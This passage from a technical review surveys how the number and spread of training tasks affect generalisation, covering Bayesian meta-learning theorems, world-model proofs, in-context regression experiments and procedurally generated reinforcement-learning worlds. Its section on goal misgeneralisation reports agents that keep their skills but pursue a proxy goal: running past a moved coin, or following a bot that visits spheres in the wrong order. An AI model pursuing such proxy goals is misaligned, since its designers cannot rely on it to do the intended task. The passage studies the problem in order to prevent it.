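$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything observed before step $t$. This is the Bayesian answer: an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the evidence so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. Sequences already appear in training with the right frequencies, and the network can do well only by using its memory to narrow down the task. A similar argument applies to agents that maximise reward, but the training is harder because no one can supply the best actions in advance.

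In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks behave like Bayes-optimal agents. They chose ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks because the exact Bayesian solution to each can be computed. In the bandit tasks, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian solution. They also trained translators between the internal states of the network and those of the Bayesian agent, and found that the translated states produced similar outputs. The match between the states themselves is weaker evidence, because it was often about as good before training. All of these tests used small problems from the training distribution.

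Suppose a boat's rudder is normal in 90 per cent of training races and reversed in the other 10 per cent, and that waves turn the boat against the rudder on one turn in five. A Bayesian agent starts a race with a belief of 0.10 that the rudder is reversed. The boat is four times as likely to turn the wrong way with a reversed rudder (80 per cent against 20 per cent), so the belief rises to 0.31 if the first turn goes the wrong way, 0.64 if the second does too, and 0.88 after a third.

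Now suppose no training race had a reversed rudder. The agent's prior probability for a reversed rudder is then zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. After a hundred wrong turns, a perfect Bayesian agent would still attribute them to extremely unlikely waves. If training had no waves either, the first wrong turn would be impossible under every task in the prior, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Ortega and colleagues note that when a network meets a combination of input and memory that never occurred in training, its accuracy depends on how well the network itself generalises. The Bayesian argument doesn't determine what the network will do in that case. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a related safety problem, which is that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty. It proposes changes to training that make agents act differently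 when they recognise that they lack knowledge.

The prior in this argument comes from the training program, whereas the prior in the epistemic POMDP may include environments that never appeared in training. For example, if training repeats the same 300 mazes, a perfect Bayesian learner would assume that a new maze is one of the 300 and try to work out which. An imperfect learner can therefore do better in new environments, just as some small transformers outperform the Bayesian estimator on tasks outside its prior.

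### Adapting to changes requires a causal model

A causal model is a graph of which variables affect which, with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what happens when someone intervenes, for instance by closing a lock gate. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They make four main assumptions:

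- The agent's decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine its reward. This fits classification and many forecasts, but not steering a boat.
- The environment matters to the decision, so no single policy is best under every distribution.
- The agent does well after any "local" intervention, which sets a variable to a value or transforms it by a rule that ignores the other variables, and after any random mixture of these.
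- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the task easier, so whatever knowledge it requires is also necessary when the change is unannounced.

If the agent's decisions are optimal after all these changes, they determine the causal model of everything upstream of the reward, for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of the reward but never its average. If the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall from the optimum, is at most $\delta$, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small $\delta$, the errors in this model grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing from its graph.

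The proof recovers the model by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a skipper chooses between an open route and a sheltered one before seeing the water. The open route gives a reward of 1 if the current is weak and 0 if it is strong, and the sheltered route always gives 0.5. An observer who knows these rewards wants to find out how often the current is strong when there is no storm upstream.

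The observer announces a lottery. With probability $q$ there will be no storm and the current will do whatever it then does; with probability $1-q$ the observer will force the current to be strong. At $q = 1$ the skipper takes the open route, at $q = 0$ the sheltered one, and suppose the switch comes at $q = 0.625$. If $p$ is the chance of a strong current without a storm, the open route's average advantage there is $0.5 - p$. At the switching point the two routes must be equally good:

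$$0.625\,(0.5 - p) + 0.375\,(-0.5) = 0$$

This gives $p = 0.2$. The observer then repeats the procedure with a storm. If $p$ changes, storms affect the current, and the observer has learned this from the skipper's choices alone. The full proof works back through the graph in this way, one variable at a time.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to work out good policies after a change. The 2024 theorem does not cover decisions that affect the environment, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, though they expect the result to extend to them. It also does not cover changes that introduce new variables, such as moving the race into three dimensions.

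### Pursuing many goals requires a predictive model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result in which actions do affect the environment. The goals vary while the environment stays fixed. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the lever, pull it, return to the start", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

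The agent has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem establishes that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

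For a lever that opens a door 80 per cent of the time, the bound works out as follows.

| Maximum goal depth $n$ | Error bound, $\delta = 0.1$ | Error bound, $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Long goals matter more than reliability in this range. The bound is also loose for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sinking the boat, then at depth 101 and $\delta = 0.1$ the permitted error is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent could meet the theorem's conditions without representing the danger at all.

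The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose the agent pulls the lever ten times, with the door closing after each pull, and can succeed in one of two ways: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The two options begin with different moves, so the first move reveals which one the agent has chosen. A perfect agent picks the likelier option. If the lever opens the door 80 per cent of the time, the agent chooses "more than $r$" up to $r = 7$ and "at most $r$" from $r = 8$, from which an observer can infer that the probability lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. More pulls narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong value of $r$, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound. The proof uses only a small set of such goals, so competence at a few simple tasks can imply a model of the whole environment.

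Richens and colleagues show that the conclusion does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work next, so we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices.

An experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions also relaxed the main assumption. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging for the method, though the environment was tiny.

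### What the theorems license

Both world-model theorems prove that an agent must contain a world model if it succeeds across the required range of changes or goals. They do not prove that training on diverse environments will produce such an agent. An agent trained on ten thousand mazes may fail in the next one, and the theorems then imply nothing about it because it does not meet their conditions.

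Richens and Everitt distinguish between having an incentive to learn a causal model and being able to learn it. Training across many environments creates the incentive, but an agent can't learn a causal model that its data do not identify. Suppose race organisers always raise a red flag when the current is strong, and the agent learns to slow down for the flag. From records of flags and currents alone, the agent cannot tell which causes the other, however many races of this kind it sees. A few races in which the organisers raise the flag at random would help, because how the environments differ matters far more here than how many there are.

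The 2025 theorem is about new goals in a familiar environment, which is narrower than its title might suggest. An agent that could reach any goal in one maze would need a good model of that maze, but not of the next one. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge. Transition probabilities can be enough to plan for any goal without determining which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent needs to know the direction of causation if someone intervenes on one of the variables.

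Some later work uses the theorem as a reason to build explicit world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops a language model that simulates environments for other agents, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. This is fair if "general-purpose" means meeting the theorem's conditions. But the theorem applies to every architecture, so a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model even if it was trained without a separate one. Whether a separate world model makes training easier has to be tested experimentally. The theorem's assumptions also fit office software badly, because an agent sees only a few windows at a time and cannot return to the state before it sent an email.

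Theorists are working on some of these restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers hidden states and randomness. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses robust decisions under uncertainty through selection theorems, which are used to infer an agent's properties from its success.

"Contain" also has a technical meaning here, which is that a procedure exists for recovering the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that this does not show the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, although it would never compute a prediction. The theorems therefore do not show whether a successful agent plans, as researchers have found some networks do, or relies on heuristics fitted to the environment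 during training. They also do not show whether the agent could derive a new heuristic when the environment changes.

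## Small experiments that vary task diversity

Some researchers make sure that a test is new by using tasks so simple that they can describe all of them. The usual choice is linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of numbers $w$, which turns an input $x$, also a list of numbers, into an output

$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If $w = (2, -1)$, for example, the input $(3, 1)$ gives 5 plus noise. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a series of inputs and outputs from one task and then predicts the output for a new input. It has to work out the task by in-context adaptation.

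These networks choose no actions and receive no reward, so they are not agents. The experiments therefore address only part of the problem, whether training on some tasks produces a way of learning that works on others. But each task is a point in a space of tasks, and the experimenter knows exactly which points training included.

### The number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew a set of $M$ eight-dimensional tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer on those tasks alone. Each training sequence had up to 16 examples, with fresh inputs and noise of variance 0.25. The test tasks were new draws from the same normal distribution, so they were strictly outside the support of the training set, but only because they were not among the $M$ tasks drawn for training.

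The experiment compares the transformer with two ideal estimators. One, the memoriser, is the Bayesian learner of the previous section with only the $M$ training tasks in its prior. Its estimate is their average, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\right)$$

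No method can achieve a lower average error in training. The other estimator is ridge regression, which finds the line that best fits the examples, with a slight pull towards zero. It is the best possible method if tasks are drawn from the full normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from the same tasks made the transformer more like the memoriser below this threshold, but more like ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. The network had plenty of opportunity to memorise, since each of 32,768 tasks would have appeared about 3,900 times in the basic run of 128 million sequences.

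Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorising estimator by the amount that most improved its score on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. This suggests that imprecise storage of the training tasks, which would blur them into something close to the full distribution, does not fully explain the transformer's performance on new tasks.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is modest given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. A network that can store more tasks seems to need more of them before it stops memorising.

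The length of training matters too. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, which are rules giving the probability of each next symbol from the current one. They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorised the chains. Between the two, it first learned a method that worked on any chain, then lost it and memorised the training chains. Above the higher one, it kept the general method. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between two circuits and the higher one to a limit on how many chains the network can store. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a similar temporary phase in a model of documents built from topics, which lasts longer as the number of topics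 grows. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training on too few tasks makes performance on new ones steadily worse. A single test during training may therefore detect a general ability that the network later loses.

### The spread of tasks

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks but always drew them from every direction in the space. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) restricted the directions instead. Their tasks are points on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1. They chose a pole and trained each transformer only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of it, a region called a cap. The cap is half the sphere at $\phi = 90°$ and the whole sphere at $\phi = 180°$.

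Goddard and colleagues trained twelve models, with $\phi$ rising from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each context contained 50 examples of a new task drawn from the cap, so every model saw about 7.4 million tasks. They then measured the error in 5° bands from the pole to the opposite side.

Without noise in the outputs, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere on the sphere, including regions from which they had never seen a task. With noise of variance 0.25, this transition happened near 135°.

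In ten dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94 per cent of all tasks and a 135° cap more than 99 per cent. However, coverage does not seem to determine the threshold, because Goddard and colleagues also found it near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere. The missing tasks are all in one region, and the furthest is 60° from the nearest training task.

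### Doing better than the Bayesian estimator

Given many examples of a task outside the cap and very little noise, a Bayesian estimator whose prior covers only the cap can do no better than settle on the nearest task inside it. The inputs have unit variance in every direction, so the expected squared error equals the squared distance between the two tasks. For two points on the sphere separated by an angle $\theta$, this is

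$$\|w - \hat{w}\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\cos\theta = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

For a test task 175° from the pole, the errors are as follows.

| Half-angle of cap, $\phi$ | Angle to nearest task in cap, $\theta$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 115° | 2.85 |
| 90° | 85° | 1.83 |
| 120° | 55° | 0.85 |
| 150° | 25° | 0.19 |

Ignoring the examples and always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With a 60° cap, the Bayesian estimator's error would be almost three times as large. The transformers beat the Bayesian estimator at this distance once the cap reached about 45°, well before they could handle the whole sphere. Above the threshold, their error was close to zero.

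Goddard and colleagues conclude that these transformers succeed outside the cap because they did not fit the Bayesian optimum. Training rewards low error on tasks from the cap, where the Bayesian estimator has the lowest possible error. A network that matched this estimator exactly would also share its failures outside the cap. The transformers did not share those failures, so they must have learned something else.

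This argument holds when the outputs are noisy, because any set of examples is then possible, however unlikely, under every task in the cap, so the training objective determines the best answer for every set. Without noise, ten examples generally identify the task exactly, and examples from a task outside the cap could never occur in training, so a network could in principle be perfect inside the cap and still succeed outside it. In practice, the transformers above the threshold were not optimal even inside the cap, where they made small errors after ten noiseless examples and the Bayesian estimator would have made none.

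Their behaviour resembled ordinary least squares, which fits a line to the examples without assuming anything about where the task lies. With only a few examples, however, models trained on narrow caps predicted tasks inside the cap better than least squares did, because training had already narrowed down roughly which direction was likely. Specialised training may therefore be better for an agent that will only work in one narrow environment.

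### Number and spread together

The 120° result comes from training with a practically unlimited supply of tasks. To see how the number of tasks and their spread interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models, four for each combination of twelve angles and ten task counts from 4 to 2,048. They counted a result as good if the error was below 1 per cent of the largest possible error, which for tasks on the far side of the sphere means a squared error below 0.04.

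The results fall into three regions when plotted by number of tasks and cap width. With too few tasks, the models learned their training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they handled new tasks inside it but not outside. With many tasks from a wide cap, they handled the whole sphere. The boundaries between the regions are partly diagonal because a wide cap needs more tasks than a narrow one to be covered as densely.

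These counts aren't directly comparable with the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768, which marks a change in the effect of further training and comes from noisy data. But the number of tasks needed and the spread needed respond differently to changes in the set-up. The number rises with the dimension of the problem and, in small networks, with depth. The angle needed stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues varied the dimension and compared networks with two, three and ten layers. Ten layers is still small, but if this held more generally, a larger network would not make up for training tasks that were too similar.

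The angle depends on the kind of task. It was about 135° for a classification task. For tasks defined by a tiny neural network with 12 parameters, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the experimenters chose the parameters.

### From linear to nonlinear tasks

In all of these tests, the training and test tasks belonged to the same family of functions. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks with 20-dimensional inputs, then gave each one examples from the other families. With enough examples, each transformer predicted about as well as a function from its own training family fitted directly to those examples. The transformer trained on linear functions also showed the spike in error that linear regression is known to have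 when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions.

Wang and colleagues then raised the number of linear training tasks to a million, far beyond the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found. This did not improve performance on quadratic functions or neural networks.

The quadratic functions have the form $y = \sum_i w_i x_i^2$, so they give the same output for $x$ and $-x$, whereas a linear rule gives opposite outputs. Since both inputs are equally likely, the best linear rule is to predict zero every time, however many examples are available. Training on more linear tasks pushes the transformer towards ridge regression, which is a linear rule, and so makes it more likely to fail on quadratic tasks.

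Wang and colleagues present their result as a refutation of the earlier finding, arguing that Raventós and colleagues barely changed the distribution between training and testing. The change was small, but the two results are compatible. The size of the change is also not the whole explanation, since a transformer trained on a 120° cap succeeds on tasks 55° from any it has seen. Whether the same method solves both the old and new tasks matters more. Least squares works equally well inside and outside the cap, so a network can learn it entirely from tasks inside, but training on linear tasks would not teach a network to square its inputs because doing so helps with none of them.

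Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows both outcomes in a single task. The transformer had to apply a linear rule to each input and report the result using arbitrary labels shown in the earlier examples. Only the model trained on the widest range of labels could use labels it had never seen in training. When a quadratic rule replaced the linear one, even that model failed. This fits Ruthenis's picture of a ready-made routine with a slot for new names, in which varied training lets the slot accept more names but leaves the routine unchanged.

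A follow-up offers a more exact account of what training covers. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analyse a simplified transformer trained on linear tasks from several separate subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents). They prove that, as contexts become very long, its error falls to the noise level for any task in the span of the training tasks, meaning any weighted sum of them. This includes sums that had no chance of occurring in training. For tasks from a subspace at an angle $\theta$ to the span, the error is

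$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where $q$ is the number of dimensions in the span. Predicting zero would give $q + \sigma^2$. At 30° the avoidable error is already a quarter of that from predicting zero, and at 90° the examples are of no use at all. However, even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, so the span alone cannot explain why Goddard and colleagues found a threshold near 120°.

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern with nonlinear functions. A transformer trained on multiples of three cosine curves, one curve at a time, could predict sums of all three, but a transformer trained on only one of the curves could not. Nonlinearity therefore does not in itself prevent this kind of generalisation, provided that training includes each component curve.

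Training on different kinds of function separately may not always be enough for a model to handle their sums. Wang and colleagues trained one transformer on linear functions, quadratic functions and neural networks, then tested it on sums of a linear and a quadratic function. It did about as well as the best of the transformers trained on a single family, which suggests that it used the most suitable family rather than adding two together. The result for sums of three fixed curves may differ because those sums have only three unknown numbers, while sums of these linear and quadratic functions have 40, but neither paper tests this explanation.

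For a laboratory choosing between more tasks in its Slack replica and tasks in other programs, these results are a reason not to rely on the number of tasks alone. They do not show how different the other programs should be. Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure task similarity outside simple cases like theirs, and there is no known way to measure the angle between, for example, answering a message and correcting a spreadsheet.

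## Agents trained from scratch in small generated worlds

Unlike the regression networks, agents in generated game worlds act and earn rewards. The experimenter still controls much of the setup, because a program builds every level from a random seed, a technique called procedural generation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presented a typical example, the platform game CoinRun. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections in the level, the size of each section and the frequency of obstacles. The agent starts at the far left and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

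The same seed always gives the same level, so a researcher can train agents on one list of seeds, test them on another, and check that the lists do not overlap. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, about 4.3 billion, which is enough for both lists. The agents start from random weights and learn only from the game, so they cannot have seen a test level in pretraining.

A game with one fixed series of levels can't be used to check whether agents generalise to new levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which added 15 games to CoinRun to make the Procgen suite, reports an experiment in which agents always trained on the same levels in the same order, and each episode ended at the first failure. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. When they were tested on randomly drawn levels, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about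 the game in general.

### How many levels it takes

The CoinRun experiment trained two kinds of network, one with three convolutional layers (the layers that process the image) and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved after 256 million steps.

| Training levels | Simple network: training / test | Deeper network: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 / 67 | 99 / 67 |
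| 500 | 98 / 71 | 99 / 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 / 73 | 98 / 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 / 78 | 98 / 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 / 88 | 98 / 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 / 90 | 98 / 98 |

For the deeper network, the generalisation gap fell from 33 points to 2 as the training set grew from 100 levels to 4,000. In Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In RandomMazes, the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 mazes, and agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of those but only 68 per cent of new ones. The agent in the opening example, trained on 300 mazes, would probably do badly in a new one.

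In the regression experiments, making a small network deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it needed before it stopped memorising. In CoinRun, by contrast, the deeper network generalised better from the same number of levels. One possible reason for the difference is that a CoinRun agent has to recognise enemies and platforms from pixels, and better vision helps on both training levels and new ones.

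Training on more levels can even improve performance on the training levels. In a harder version of the game with several coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The paper attributes the rise to easy levels teaching skills that help on hard ones.

### Running past the coin

These test levels are all new draws from the training distribution, so they share its regularities. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same behaviour in training, however many levels are generated. The mazes had the same problem, with the reward in the upper right corner.

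In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end were tested on levels with the coin in a random place. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal.

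The researchers made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was pursuing. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

The average reward does not show most of this failure, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about preventing the failure, a similarly trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and places where the agent could get stuck. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*,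 made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

Researchers therefore need to score an agent's competence separately from the goal it pursues. The 2021 experiment counted how often the agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end without the coin. These failures have different remedies. An agent that falls into lava may need more ordinary training levels, while one that runs past the coin needs levels where the coin is somewhere else.

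The consequences can differ too. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that trained alongside an expert bot, which visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe its reward.

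Deciding whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all requires a definition. The 2021 paper compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. Under one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$; under the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for responding to observations:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

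Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralisation means that test reward is low but the agent explanation fits better on average. In tests on artificial paths in a small grid, the method assigned a probability above 0.999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and about 0.07 that a mostly random path did. The sums become impractical to compute in larger worlds.

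Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the test setting. They count it as capable if it could learn the task there quickly compared with learning from scratch. This excludes agents that miss the coin because they could not have reached it.

### What a few moved coins change

When just 2 per cent of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had the coin in a random place, the agent missed it far less often. Adding tens of thousands of ordinary levels could not have had this effect. However, the change also put moved coins in the training distribution, so the later test no longer shows how the agent copes with something it has never met.

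Shah and colleagues have better evidence on that point. They trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level, and these agents also collected coins in the other 80 per cent, where no coin had appeared in training. Once the coin was slightly separated from the end of the level, going to the coin was a better policy than going to the end, and it worked throughout the level. This resembles the regression result in which a method learned inside a wide enough cap also worked outside it.

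Agents needed more variation in mazes, so a little is not always enough. When the goal could be anywhere within a region in the upper right corner during training, agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

An agent's own success can also take it outside its training distribution. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed every monster, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

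### Varying one part of the task at a time

If the effect of diversity depends on what varies, an experiment should vary one thing at a time. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a world called Banyan for this purpose. An agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid of walls and coloured objects and has to make a particular object. Putting certain objects next to each other combines them into a new one, and some objects can change into others by themselves when the agent acts on them. Each task has three parts:

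- The layout fixes the walls and the starting positions of the objects.
- The tree shape, or topology, fixes the order of the sub-goals. With four starting objects, for example, the agent might make two pairs and join the results, or start with one pair and add the other two objects one by one.
- The object assignment determines which objects fill the places in the tree.

The agent sees the whole grid and the goal object but not the tree. The rules for what each combination produces are the same in every task, so the agent can learn them in training. Some wrong combinations use up an object the agent needs and end the episode with a penalty.

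In the basic experiment, an agent trains on one set of tasks, $d_1$, and then continues training on a new set, $d_2$. If $S_{\text{start}}$ and $S_{\text{end}}$ are its success rates at the start and end of training on a set, the transfer gap is

$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i) - S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$$

An agent that finishes the first set at 0.8 and begins the second at 0.3 has a transfer gap of −0.5. This is roughly the generalisation gap with its sign reversed, and it too can be zero for an agent that does badly everywhere. Backward transfer measures how training up to set $k$ changes success on an earlier set $i$:

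$$B(k,i) = S_{\text{end}}(d_i;k) - S_{\text{end}}(d_i;i)$$

Here $S_{\text{end}}(d_i;k)$ is success on set $i$ after training on set $k$. A negative value means the agent has forgotten some of what it had learned.

The transfer gap moved towards zero when the first set had more layouts, object assignments or tree shapes. This held for PPO and for PQN, an algorithm that predicts the future reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. In Banyan, however, only more tree shapes clearly improved backward transfer. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse one order of sub-goals across many layouts and objects, whereas each new tree shape requires its own order, so the agent has to learn more about how tasks fit together.

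Part of the experiment was repeated in a point-mass world, where the agent steers a point around an arena and carries objects to a combining station. With one object assignment in the first set, the transfer gap was about −0.95, an almost total loss of skill. With 1,000 assignments, the gap shrank to about −0.5, but success still fell by about 50 percentage points even though these trees had only one or two levels. Backward transfer rose from about −0.8 to about 0, so varying the objects did reduce forgetting here. Tree shapes may therefore have a special role only in Banyan.

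### Ten sets of tasks in succession

Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets in a row, varying layouts and tree shapes together. With 16 layouts and 16 tree shapes, each set had 256 combinations, and success at the end of each set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, or 65,536 combinations, the agents' success barely fell when the tasks changed, but it also rose very little afterwards. It was about 0.79 at the end of the third set and 0.81 at the end of the tenth.

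Meanwhile, the high-diversity agents kept getting better at old tasks. Their success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 over the whole sequence, although they never trained on that set again.

The scores of 0.94 and 0.81 both measure success on tasks the agent has just been practising. An agent with 256 combinations can learn many of them individually, while one with 65,536 gets much less practice on each, so the lower score does not mean that high diversity produced worse generalisation. Seth and colleagues make a similar distinction, concluding that the agents stopped specialising but kept learning.

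The agents ended up better on the first set than on the tenth, and lack of practice on each combination doesn't explain this. If later training had only improved their general skill, the two scores should have been similar, unless the tenth set was harder. Seth and colleagues suspect that what an agent learns early shapes how it handles everything afterwards, though they have not tested this.

The plateau remained when Seth and colleagues used larger networks or replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. It also persisted after each of three standard remedies: replacing little-used units in the network, returning to earlier tasks for extra practice, and giving each set its own output layer. The last remedy also removed the improvement on old tasks, which suggests that the improvement depends on shared outputs. Most of these experiments used only three random seeds, and none tested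 combinations of remedies.

The result for a single change of tasks, which favours diversity, matters more than the plateau for an agent whose weights stay fixed after training. The plateau matters to a developer who plans to keep training the same agent as its work changes.

### New levels from familiar parts

Large numbers of generated tasks can give a false impression of variety. In *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning*, Brennan, Williams and colleagues (2024) offer 36 trillion environments in an open-source version of DeepMind's XLand by combining six million terrains with six million sets of rules. They point out that the tasks consist of a small number of components. This helps agents reuse what they have learned, but an agent's results on combinations it has not trained on are weak evidence of how it would handle a new component.

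The same limit applies to Banyan. Success on a new tree shape shows that the agent can handle sub-goals in an order it has not practised, so it is not just replaying a stored sequence. It might have worked out a plan for the new tree, or it might equally have a general routine that works for most trees, such as making any combination that leads towards the goal. Success rates cannot distinguish between these. A harder test would leave one kind of interaction, such as transforming a single object, out of training and then introduce it.

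*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) has a much wider range of tasks. It generates two-dimensional physics problems from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the agent may have to control a car, a walking robot or a pinball machine. Many random levels are impossible or trivial, so the training method favours levels with high "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's current success rate on a level. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds.

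After training for up to 5 billion steps, agents attempted 74 levels designed by people. They solved most of the small levels and some of the medium-sized ones without practice, but made slow and uneven progress on the large ones. These levels look quite unlike random ones, but Matthews and colleagues state that they lie inside the support of the training distribution, because the generator could in principle have produced them. The levels are therefore a demanding test of rare cases under familiar physics. When Seth and colleagues used Kinetix for their sequence of ten sets, they found the same plateau at high diversity as in Banyan.

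The results on one Kinetix level come close to showing a new strategy. In Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target, which at first lowers its reward, to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent solved it about 5 per cent of the time without having trained on it, and reliably after a little further training. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was exceptional, and that general training made such a difference on only 2 of the 74 levels.

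Varied training taught the agent something that practice on Car-Ramp alone did not. The agent may have combined what it knew about speed and gaps for the first time on Car-Ramp, or it may already have learned to take a run-up in some of the random levels. To tell which, someone would have to search the training episodes for cases where the agent moved away from the target to gain speed.

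## New strategies in large game-training runs

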